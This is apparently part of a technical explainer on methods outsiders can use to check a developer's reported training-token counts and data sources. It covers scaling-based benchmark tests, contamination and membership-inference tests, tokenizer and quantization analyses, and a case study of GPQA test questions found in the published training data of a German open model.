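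Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the noise from each one, but it does not remove an efficiency advantage that raises all the scores together. A developer with unusually good data could exceed the trend on all 24 benchmarks without training on any unreported tokens.

### Testing against an upper boundary

Instead of asking what an average model achieves, an observer can estimate the highest score that developers normally reach with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026. They fitted an S-shaped curve designed so that 98% of models score below it:

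boundary = y₀ + L ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

The constant y₀ sets the bottom of the curve, L sets its height, and a and b set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), and 54% on MATH Level 5. An 8-billion-parameter model reaches that compute after training on about 21 trillion tokens. If such a model scored well above 56% on MMLU-Pro, either its developer used better methods than nearly all other developers or the reported compute is too low.

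A boundary can support such a claim only if it doesn't shift over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Up to 4% of new models could therefore be above it on those benchmarks, twice the intended rate, even if every developer reports compute accurately.

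For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 kept rising, from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Better post-training can apparently produce very large gains in mathematics without a larger model. Knowledge tests are therefore better for checking pretraining token counts. Base models already score near the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training has less room to raise the score.

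This test misses most understated token counts, because a developer with ordinary methods can leave out many tokens and still score below the limit for its reported compute. It works best on a developer whose scores are already near that limit.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also compared two math benchmarks to look for contamination. AIME 2025 is a competition whose questions appeared in February 2025, while MATH-500 is older than every model they tested. If models released after February 2025 had trained on the AIME questions, they should score higher on AIME than their MATH-500 results predict. The regression was

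log-odds(AIME) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after AIME, 0 if before)

With 90 models, γ was positive, but p was 0.15, meaning that a result at least this far from zero would occur 15% of the time if there were no real shift. This is not clear evidence of inflated scores, though modest contamination remains possible. The test covers the newer models as a group, so even a clear result would not identify which developer had used the questions. It needs no compute figures, so it is suitable for closed models.

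### Benchmarks that do not follow a simple trend

All these methods depend on scores changing predictably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from the experiments by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

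Small changes in the setup could alter the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, scores improved steadily in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another. The two teams used some of the same training data, but different models and numbers of answer choices. Applying a trend from one leaderboard to scores from another can therefore make a model's score look higher than expected for reasons unrelated to the model.

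Predictions are more reliable for averages over many tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) extrapolates overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to ten times as much compute, with an average error of 6 percentage points. Predictions for individual tasks were more erratic, and some had very large errors. Even the 6-point error on overall scores is about as large as the gain from doubling the training tokens of a model that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro.

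An observer should plot the reference models' scores against compute for each benchmark and discard benchmarks without a clear trend. The observer should do this before seeing the tested model's scores, because otherwise they could keep only the benchmarks on which that model does well.

### What different patterns suggest

How an excess is spread across benchmarks can help distinguish its possible causes. The table shows the pattern each cause would produce on its own.

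| Cause | Pattern across benchmarks | After equal fine-tuning | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general text | Small gains on most benchmarks, including knowledge tests, and lower loss on fresh text | Most of the excess remains | Indirect; better data can leave the same pattern |
| Targeted data | Large gains on one type of task or question format | Most of the excess disappears if the practice data match the task | Strong for MMLU and GSM8K, weaker for harder benchmarks |
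| Contamination | Gains on published questions but not on new ones of the same kind | Some excess can remain, because the other models have not seen the answers | Strong in controlled experiments, weak from scores alone |
| Distillation | Gains where the teacher is strong, such as mathematics | Some excess remains | Limited, mainly from math models |

The evidence for the first row is indirect because none of these studies trained a model on undisclosed extra tokens and then tried to detect them. But general ability correlates with compute within a model family, so the prediction is reasonable.

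Targeted training data can be hard to recognize because it doesn't always produce a single unusually high score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select web pages that resemble benchmark questions. The method scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to the questions, trains a classifier on those scores, and uses it to rank the rest of the collection. A developer can target many benchmarks at once this way, and the resulting broad improvement looks like the effect of training on more general text. The total number of tokens need not change. The highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied questions might find nothing.

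Training that targets a particular subject can greatly distort the token estimate. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their regression on MATH Level 5, the gap in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers targeted math. Again assuming normal residuals, a model would have to score as if it had used about 29 times its reported compute to stand out at the 5% level. If a model far exceeds the trend in mathematics but not on knowledge tests, unreported general text is an unlikely explanation.

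Contamination and targeted data can both raise a single benchmark's score, but protected or very new questions help distinguish the two causes. The creators of a public leaderboard chose GPQA partly because its authors restrict access to the questions, and MuSR, a reasoning test, partly because it was new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models still led on both, and that the lead vanished after fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions. Practice with the format explains this better than memorized answers. An observer needs the more direct tests for contamination to show that a particular model saw a particular benchmark.

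## Finding particular data the developer did not mention

An observer can also test whether the developer trained on particular text, such as a book, a website or a benchmark. A positive result can show that the developer's description of its data is incomplete. The developer's token count may also be wrong, depending on how much of it the declared sources already account for.

### From an undeclared source to a false count

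Suppose a developer reports 15 trillion training tokens and lists its sources as web pages, code and encyclopedias. An observer then proves that the developer also used a 200-billion-token collection of books. The count could still be right, because the 15 trillion tokens may include the books. To show that it is wrong, the observer has to add up the parts:

unreported tokens ≥ S + U − D_reported

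S is the smallest number of tokens the developer could have processed from the declared sources, counting repeats. U is the same minimum for the undeclared source. If the declared sources supplied 15 trillion tokens and the developer used all the books, the total is at least 15.2 trillion, which is 1.3% more than the reported 15 trillion. If the observer can be sure of only 14 trillion from the declared sources, the minimum total is 0.8 trillion below the reported count and is no evidence against it.

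Observers rarely know either number well. Few developers publish a token total for each source, and a test on sample passages can show that a developer used part of a source without showing how much.

### Membership inference

Membership inference gives each text a score that should be higher if the text was in the training data. The simplest method gives higher scores to text with lower loss, since models usually predict text better after training on it. But some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it.

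*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a score called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least expected tokens:

1. Run the text through the model and record the probability it gives each token.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, for example the lowest 20%.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. If the average is above a chosen threshold, classify the text as training data.

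An unseen passage usually contains a few names or unusual words to which the model gives very low probabilities. Training on the passage should raise those probabilities.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On WikiMIA, a benchmark introduced in the same paper, Min-K% Prob had an AUC 7.4% higher than the strongest earlier method. It worked better on larger models and longer texts.

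A test with a respectable AUC can still make many false accusations. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.72, and the scores of seen and unseen texts follow normal distributions with the same spread. With a threshold that flags 5% of unseen texts, the test finds only about 21% of the training texts. If an observer checks 10,000 texts and 100 of them were in the training data, the test correctly flags 21 and wrongly flags 495.

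Later methods try to correct weaknesses in earlier ones. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text made of common words, and proposes a calibrated score instead. Min-K%++ normalizes the token probabilities, but it needs probabilities for the model's entire vocabulary, which closed models generally don't provide.

### Date and topic mistaken for membership

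Much of the reported success of these tests came from how researchers chose the texts. WikiMIA consists of passages from Wikipedia pages about events. *Gap-K%* (2026), which tests a newer score on WikiMIA, explains that the labels depend on timestamps. Older pages count as training data and newer ones as unseen. A test can therefore do well by separating old events from recent ones, even if it can't tell whether the model saw a particular page.

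Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed most of the difference between training text and other text by using the Pythia models, whose training dataset, the Pile, is public and has a held-out portion from the same sources. Most membership tests did barely better than guessing.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr built classifiers that used only the texts, without querying a model. These classifiers outperformed the published tests on WikiMIA and several similar benchmarks. They can't detect membership, so they must have relied on other differences between the texts, such as dates and vocabulary.

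Stronger tests exist, but outsiders can rarely run them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models with and without particular texts to learn how each text affects the loss. Their tests did better than guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. To repeat this for a large commercial model, an outsider would need similar training data and a lot of compute.

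Any observer can use the blind classifier as a control. Before testing the model, the observer trains a simple classifier to separate the suspected texts from the comparison texts. If the classifier can tell them apart, the two groups differ in some way besides membership, and the observer needs a better comparison group.

### Dataset inference

Many weak membership scores can add up to strong evidence about a whole dataset. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) gives the example of a writer who suspects that a developer trained on their books. A trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, gets access to the model's token probabilities and uses them to compare the published books with similar text by the same writer that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts.

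The third party calculates several membership scores for every passage and uses half the passages to learn which combination separates the groups best. It then applies that combination to the other half and tests whether the published passages score higher on average. In experiments on parts of the Pile, this method detected the training data with p-values below 0.1 and gave no false positives.

Averaging helps even when the combined score is weak. Suppose its AUC is only 0.55, which makes it nearly useless for judging a single passage. With 1,000 published and 1,000 unpublished passages, and normally distributed scores, the expected difference between the averages is about 4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 attempts.

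Averaging also makes any other difference between the groups easier to detect. An editor has usually polished the published chapters, which may make them easier to predict than the drafts. This could produce the same difference in scores, and an equally small p-value, even if the developer never used the books.

Two methods do not need token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's responses, though it can fail if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspected dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the dataset was in the original training data. This method requires a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

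### The benchmark-order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to test, with a known false-positive rate, whether a model was trained on the benchmark. The questions usually have no natural order, so a model that never saw the benchmark should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than any other. If it assigns the published order a much higher probability, it probably learned that order from a copy of the benchmark file.

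In the basic version, the observer joins all the questions in their published order and records the probability the model gives the whole sequence. The observer then repeats this for m random shuffles and calculates

p = (number of shuffles more likely than the published order + 1) ÷ (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, p is 0.01 if none is more likely than the published order. Stronger evidence requires a smaller p-value, which takes more shuffles and therefore more computation.

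A faster version splits the benchmark into blocks of neighboring questions and shuffles only within each block. For block i, the observer calculates

s_i = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders.

A t-test then checks whether the average of s_i is above zero. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, an observer who flags benchmarks with p-values below 0.05 will wrongly flag about 5% of unseen benchmarks. This guarantee is exact for the basic version and approximate for the faster one.

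Oren and colleagues checked how much contamination the test can detect by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, into which they had mixed ten benchmark samples. The faster test missed all three samples that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four copies.

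They also tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and other public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread copying. The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The usual correction for 35 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0014, so this result is borderline. Checking 65 benchmark files for a 7-billion-parameter model took less than a day.

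The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example because the file contains numbered questions or groups similar ones together. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the files that make up MMLU because the test flagged them for models that could not have seen them. The test also misses reworded questions, and it can't detect a file whose questions the developer shuffled before training, because the model didn't learn them in the published order.

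A positive result identifies only a very small part of the training data. All the benchmark copies in the first experiment totaled 20 million tokens, which would be about 0.0001% of a 15-trillion-token training run.

### Comparing test questions with new ones

If the order test can't be used, an observer can compare the model's loss on a benchmark with its loss on newly written questions of the same kind. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Skywork*, a technical report on a Chinese-English model. They had GPT-4 write problems similar to those in GSM8K, then calculated

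Δ₁ = loss on test problems − loss on new problems.

A value near zero is normal, and a strongly negative one suggests that the model trained on the test problems. For most of the models tested, the gap was about 0.1 nats per token or less. For Aquila2-34B, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the loss on the test problems was about 0.5 nats lower than on the new ones. The academy separately acknowledged that a math dataset it had used contained the GSM8K test set.

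The comparison depends on how well the new problems match the old ones. Problems written by GPT-4 may be easier to predict than those written by people, which would hide contamination. The observer can reduce this error by calculating the average Δ₁ of models that predate the benchmark and subtracting it from the tested model's Δ₁.

Wei and colleagues also compared each model's loss on the test problems with its loss on GSM8K's published training problems. Several had a much lower loss on the training problems, so their developers probably used the training set. Using it is a permitted form of test-task training and doesn't leak the test.

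An observer without access to token probabilities can compare a model's scores on older and newer problems. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes how OpenAI reported strong GPT-4 results on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. The programmer Horace He then found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the newer problems could have been harder.

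### Knowledge of events after the stated cutoff

Many developers state when their training data ends. If a model can answer questions about later events, the developer must have used later data somewhere in training. To test this, an observer writes questions about events from each month around the stated cutoff, turns off any web search, and looks for the month in which accuracy falls to chance.

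Suppose a model correctly answers 40 out of 100 four-option questions about events after its stated cutoff. Random guessing would do this well less than 0.1% of the time. But a model can sometimes beat random guessing without later data, for instance by picking the favorite in an election. The observer should therefore give the same questions to a similar model whose data certainly ended before those events, and count only the difference between the two scores.

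A model that knows about events after its stated cutoff may have learned about them in fine-tuning, since the developer may have stated the cutoff for pretraining only. Such knowledge therefore doesn't show that the main pretraining run lasted longer than reported. A few million tokens of recent news could be enough for the model to answer the test questions, so the test gives almost no information about the total amount of training data.

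An early apparent cutoff is equally uninformative, because a model can appear to have less recent data than its developer used. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predict versions of the same Wikipedia pages from different dates. The version a model predicted best was often much older than the model's stated cutoff, partly because recent collections of web pages contain many old copies of the same text.

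### What a tokenizer shows about the data mixture

A released tokenizer can point to whole categories of undeclared text, such as a language or a type of code, because the order of its merges depends on how common each pair of adjacent tokens was. Each merge shows that the chosen pair was at least as common as every other pair when it was merged.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this in *Data Mixture Inference Attack*. They counted pairs in sample texts from each language or subject, then searched for the proportions that best satisfy

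Σ αᵢ × cᵢ(chosen pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ × cᵢ(any other pair)

at every merge. Here αᵢ is the share of category i in the hidden text, and cᵢ is how often the pair occurs in the sample for that category. They estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's was code.

If the developer doubles the text in every category, both sides of the inequality double and the merges stay the same, so a tokenizer reveals only the proportions of the categories.

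*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* estimates how often individual tokens occur in hidden text from their positions in the vocabulary of a tokenizer built from that text. The estimates use a relationship between position and frequency found in tokenizers trained on known text, where it is similar across languages and subjects.

They tested the method on the tokenizer of SmolLM, one of the few models with public training data. The average relative error was about 5.7% for individual tokens and 6% for the shares of the three main sources. Hayase and colleagues' method had an error of 9.1% for those shares.

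Even an accurate estimate of one data type's share can fit either extra data or a different mix within the reported total. Suppose a developer reports 15 trillion tokens, 10% of them code, but the tokenizer suggests that code makes up 25%. If the reported figure of 13.5 trillion non-code tokens is correct, the total must be 13.5 ÷ 0.75 = 18 trillion. But the total could still be 15 trillion if the developer used more code and less of everything else.

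The tokenizer may also provide no evidence about the model's own training data, because developers can build it from different text or take it from another model. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) used the tokenizer of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 for Soofi S, the model they describe in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The tokenizer's vocabulary therefore reflects NVIDIA's choice of text and not the large share of German they added to the training data.

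### Whether memorization can yield a total

Models memorize some of their training data, but it is difficult to estimate the token count from how much a model has memorized, because its memory fills up early in a long training run.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Models of the GPT type stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this gives

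8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Such a model has a loss of 2.022 nats per token, as calculated earlier, so each token takes about 2.9 bits to store. Its capacity can therefore hold about 10 billion tokens of text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens and one trained on 30 trillion would both fill that capacity long before training ended, so they would memorize about the same total amount.

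The extra data reduces the model's capacity per token, from about 0.002 bits at 15 trillion tokens to about 0.001 at 30 trillion. Morris and colleagues found that membership inference becomes less accurate as this ratio falls, and fitted a curve to the relationship. In principle, an observer could measure the accuracy of membership inference and use the curve to estimate the number of training tokens.

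The curve is flat above about 100 training tokens per parameter, where it predicts that membership inference on an average text is no better than guessing. A current model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has 1,875 tokens per parameter, so doubling its data would barely change the predicted result. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* likewise cites an earlier theoretical result that membership inference approaches guessing as the training set grows.

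This also limits dataset inference. If the AUC for a single passage falls to 0.501, an observer needs about 860,000 passages in each group to expect a p-value of 0.01, even with a perfect comparison group. An observer can still detect text that a developer repeated many times, but such text isn't representative of the whole dataset.

Another approach is to make the model reproduce memorized text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated large amounts of text and searched a collection of web data for exact matches at least 50 tokens long. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes stopped and began to output training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct examples with about $200 of queries.

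They also estimated how much memorized text remained to be found, with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. The more often later matches repeat earlier ones, the more of the text the model can reproduce the observer has probably already found.

That estimate covers only the training text that the model can reproduce. Estimating the total amount of training text also requires the fraction that the model memorized, which depends on the model's size, how many times the text was repeated and when it appeared in training. An observer who finds a million distinct 50-token passages has proof of 50 million training tokens, or 0.0003% of a 15-trillion-token training set.

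### Why failing to find memorized text proves little

Models also forget text that they once memorized. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues found that most of a benchmark gain in OLMo-7B disappeared during later training. They also trained smaller models from random weights. When these models were trained on more than five times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, they could forget even benchmark questions that had appeared 144 times in training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets about 94 times the recommended number.

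Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With a decay setting of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 10⁻⁴, each step multiplies the remaining effect of earlier updates by 0.99999. After 500,000 steps, the share that remains is

0.99999^500,000 = 0.7%.

In their experiments, models forgot examples even faster than this calculation predicts. They concluded that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the specific examples from the beginning of training. These models may still benefit from general patterns in that text. An undeclared source used early in training can therefore improve a model without leaving passages an observer can detect.

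### GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S

In July 2026, outsiders found test questions in the training data of Soofi S because its developer, a German consortium, had published the data. The model has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active per token. The consortium reported training it on about 27 trillion tokens and listed the amount from each source.

One source, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. Members of the public found that it also contained reworded questions from GPQA's test set, including GPQA-Diamond, its best-known subset. Droste and colleagues checked their records and confirmed this.

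The cause was a misleading label. GPQA has no training set, but the site Hugging Face stores its test questions under the default name "train". The consortium's software selected data by that name, so it included the whole test. A wider audit found the same error for three other benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks), none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

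The model's scores did not clearly show that test questions were in its training data. During the training stage that included QA-base, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 questions out of 198. But in the same stage the model also gained 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The GPQA score rose gradually, without a jump when the test questions entered the data.

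The benchmark-order test would also have missed the reworded questions, since it detects exact copies. Comparing the original questions with new ones might have shown a difference, but only if training on the reworded versions also lowered the loss on the originals.

The contamination affected one of the model's advertised results. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the consortium first gave a GPQA-Diamond score 9.6 points above that of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. In the revised report, published by July 24, the consortium removed GPQA, recalculated the averages for all 16 models, and said the ranking did not change. Ellamind, a consortium member, also tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the other results, according to The Decoder.

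The consortium released a corrected version of QA-base and now checks each benchmark's original publication to see which questions are for training. It also searches the final training data for word sequences that match its tests. That search can miss reworded questions like the ones in this case. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) instead searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data for passages similar in meaning to benchmark questions, and found high rates of contamination.

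None of this made the reported token count wrong, because the consortium calculated it from training steps and batch size, so it included these tokens whatever they contained. QA-base had 143 million tokens in English and 187 million in German, and the consortium planned ten passes through both, or 3.3 billion in total. That is about 0.01% of the 27 trillion tokens, and the GPQA questions were only part of QA-base.

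Even for this unusually well-documented model, an outsider could not have detected 3.3 billion missing tokens by adding up the sources. The listed sources for the first training phase come to about 23 trillion tokens, but the run processed only 20 trillion of them. The figures for individual sources also come from several tokenizers. Finding an undeclared source would not by itself cast doubt on the total unless that source contained trillions of tokens.

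## Reading training length from released weights

Text loss, benchmark scores and memorized passages all depend on what the training text contained as well as how much of it there was. If the developer releases the weights, an observer can also check them for traces of training length. Rounding the weights to fewer bits often damages a model more after long training, and the vectors that represent individual tokens can grow or shrink in magnitude as training continues. Both effects can be large, but they also depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate.

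### Loss added by quantization

Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so most weights change slightly and the loss usually rises. GPTQ, a common method, chooses the rounded values to change each layer's output on sample text as little as possible. To find the added loss, the observer measures the loss on the same text before and after quantization and takes the difference.

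Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, measured this for more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints of the open Pythia models. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the checkpoints had seen between 1 and 206 billion tokens. The best fit was

added loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 ÷ (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

P is the number of bits per weight, and N here excludes embedding parameters. The added loss grows roughly with the square root of the token count and is smaller for larger models. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the added loss by almost five.

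Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the weights change less as training continues. Early in training, they change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to work despite large shifts. Later, they change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding moves them well outside their recent range.

To estimate a token count, the observer solves the formula for D:

D = (added loss × N^0.2261 × P^5.4967 ÷ 0.017)^(1/0.5251)

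For a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the paper's table of predictions gives 4.5 trillion tokens for an added loss of 0.2 nats and 8.4 trillion for 0.3 nats. The printed formula gives 3.8 and 8.2 trillion. The table's values follow a steeper curve, so they probably come from a separate fit to the 4-bit results.

If the formula held for current models, this would be a far more sensitive test than ordinary loss. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the formula predicts an added loss of 0.40 nats after 15 trillion tokens and 0.57 after 30 trillion. Doubling the tokens would thus raise the added loss by 0.17 nats, about 25 times the 0.007 nats by which it lowers the ordinary loss. An observer who measured the added loss to within 10% could estimate the token count to within about 20%.

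But 15 trillion tokens is 73 times the length of the longest training run used to fit the formula. Ouyang and colleagues found that a formula of the same form also fit Llama and Qwen models, but with constants fitted to those models. They also warn that developers now train in several stages, which may change how a model responds to quantization.

### The effect of the learning rate

The checkpoints from each Pythia model came from a single run in which the learning rate fell as the token count rose, so either change could have made the later checkpoints more fragile. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) separated the two by studying models whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end.

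One of these was SmolLM3, which kept a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its 4-bit quantization error rose quickly at the start and then stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens. It jumped when the developers began to lower the learning rate. The formula predicts that the error would more than triple between 1 and 10 trillion tokens.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at several points, the earliest at 12 billion. The resulting models had similar errors, although the formula predicts about three times as much added loss at 100 billion tokens as at 12 billion.

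The error did grow with the token count under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run. Even then, changing the peak learning rate affected the error more than changing the length of training did. The error also had several other causes.

| Change in training | Effect on quantization error | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the learning rate at the end | Sharp rise | SmolLM3, OpenSci 1.3B, their own 160M models |
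| Higher peak learning rate | Fall | 160M models, OLMo 2 7B |
| Stronger weight decay | Smaller fall | 160M models |
| Averaging several checkpoints | Fall | OLMo 2, OLMo 1B, 160M models |
| Extending the context window | Fall | SmolLM3 |
| Mid-training on reasoning | Large rise | SmolLM3 |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | Fall | SmolLM3 |

An observer who ignored these causes could badly misjudge the number of training tokens. For example, if a low final learning rate doubled the added loss, the formula would give a token count 3.7 times as high.

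The test may still work for comparing two models of the same size, trained with the same method and cosine schedule. If the reference model's token count is known, the constants for size and bits cancel:

D = D_ref × (added loss ÷ reference added loss)^(1/0.5251)

Suppose the reference model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and has an added loss of 0.10 nats, while the tested model has an added loss of 0.12. The formula then gives about 21 trillion tokens for the tested model. The observer should use base models and quantize both with the same software, settings and sample text. The estimate assumes that the exponent from Pythia holds for these models, which the observer can check only with several reference models of different training lengths.

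Quantization error can also provide evidence about how a training run ended. If a developer releases two checkpoints and says the learning rate was constant between them, a sudden jump in error suggests an undeclared stage with a falling rate. But this stage could be short, so the jump does not show how many tokens the developer left out.

### Fragility under fine-tuning

Long training can also make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored more than 2% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on several benchmarks, about the same as a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

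The effect did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models at up to 3 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If the threshold rises in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. That is within the range of token counts reported for current models, but far beyond the 3 trillion tested.

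The OLMo checkpoints have the same weakness as the Pythia ones, since checkpoints trained on more tokens also had lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and then added random noise to the weights. In their main example, a 30-million-parameter model, the same amount of noise did more damage after longer training. This is evidence that training length itself has an effect, at least for small models trained on a cosine schedule.

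Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the fragility to the learning rate. They start from a result about sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss can rise when the weights move. In simpler training methods with a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to level off near 2/η. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit, so the model can settle where small changes to its weights raise the loss more.

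Rofin and colleagues checked this by adding noise to checkpoints of five models and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, sensitivity to the noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. At the same point, SmolLM3 also began to lose more of its general ability in fine-tuning. They note that this evidence is partly correlational, and most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

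Adding noise to released weights is easy, but the result doesn't give a token count without a reference model from a similar run. Springer and colleagues also scaled the noise to the weights' random values before training, which outsiders may have to guess. Fine-tuning is harder to use because the result depends on the learning rate the observer chooses, and even a fragile model may lose very little performance if the rate is low enough.

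### Embedding norms and token frequency

A language model begins processing text by looking up a row of numbers for each token in a table called the input embedding. Training changes a token's row when the token appears in the text, so the row's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can indicate how often the token appeared.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find glitch tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but were rare or absent in its training text and can trigger strange output. For the open model OLMo v1.7, they had counts of how often each token appeared in training, and the norms and related measures correlated strongly with those counts across ten orders of magnitude.

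Zhang and colleagues, whose tokenizer measurements appear earlier, applied the idea to four models with undisclosed training data. They first needed rows of the embedding table that had never been used. Developers often make this table slightly larger than the vocabulary to suit the hardware. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has 248,320 rows but only 248,077 tokens, which leaves 243 rows with no corresponding token. They used the median norm of these rows as the zero point.

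They then used the public text from their tokenizer comparison to estimate how often ordinary tokens occur, and plotted norm against frequency. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm rises from 0.78 for the rarest tokens in the plot to 1.11 for tokens that make up about one in 6,000, then falls to 1.05 for the most common ones. They link this reversal to a known effect in which training pulls the rows of very common tokens toward a shared direction. Because the curve rises and then falls, the same norm can correspond to two frequencies. Even on the rising part, doubling a token's frequency adds only about 0.02 to its norm.

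The method was tested on the byte tokens that models use to spell out rare characters, by comparing their estimated frequency with their frequency in the public text.

| Model | Never-used rows | Their median norm | Median norm of ordinary tokens | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 3 | 0.0191 | 1.60 | About 10% too low |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 243 | 0.2277 | 0.93 | 4 times too low |
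| Qwen3.5-9B | 243 | 0.1992 | 0.89 | About 50 times too low |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 478 | 0 | 0.81 | About 60 times too low |

The last column compares medians for the whole group of byte tokens, so estimates for individual tokens can be further off. The errors for Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B are large because their byte tokens lie beyond the fold. The public text is also only a guess at the real training mixture.

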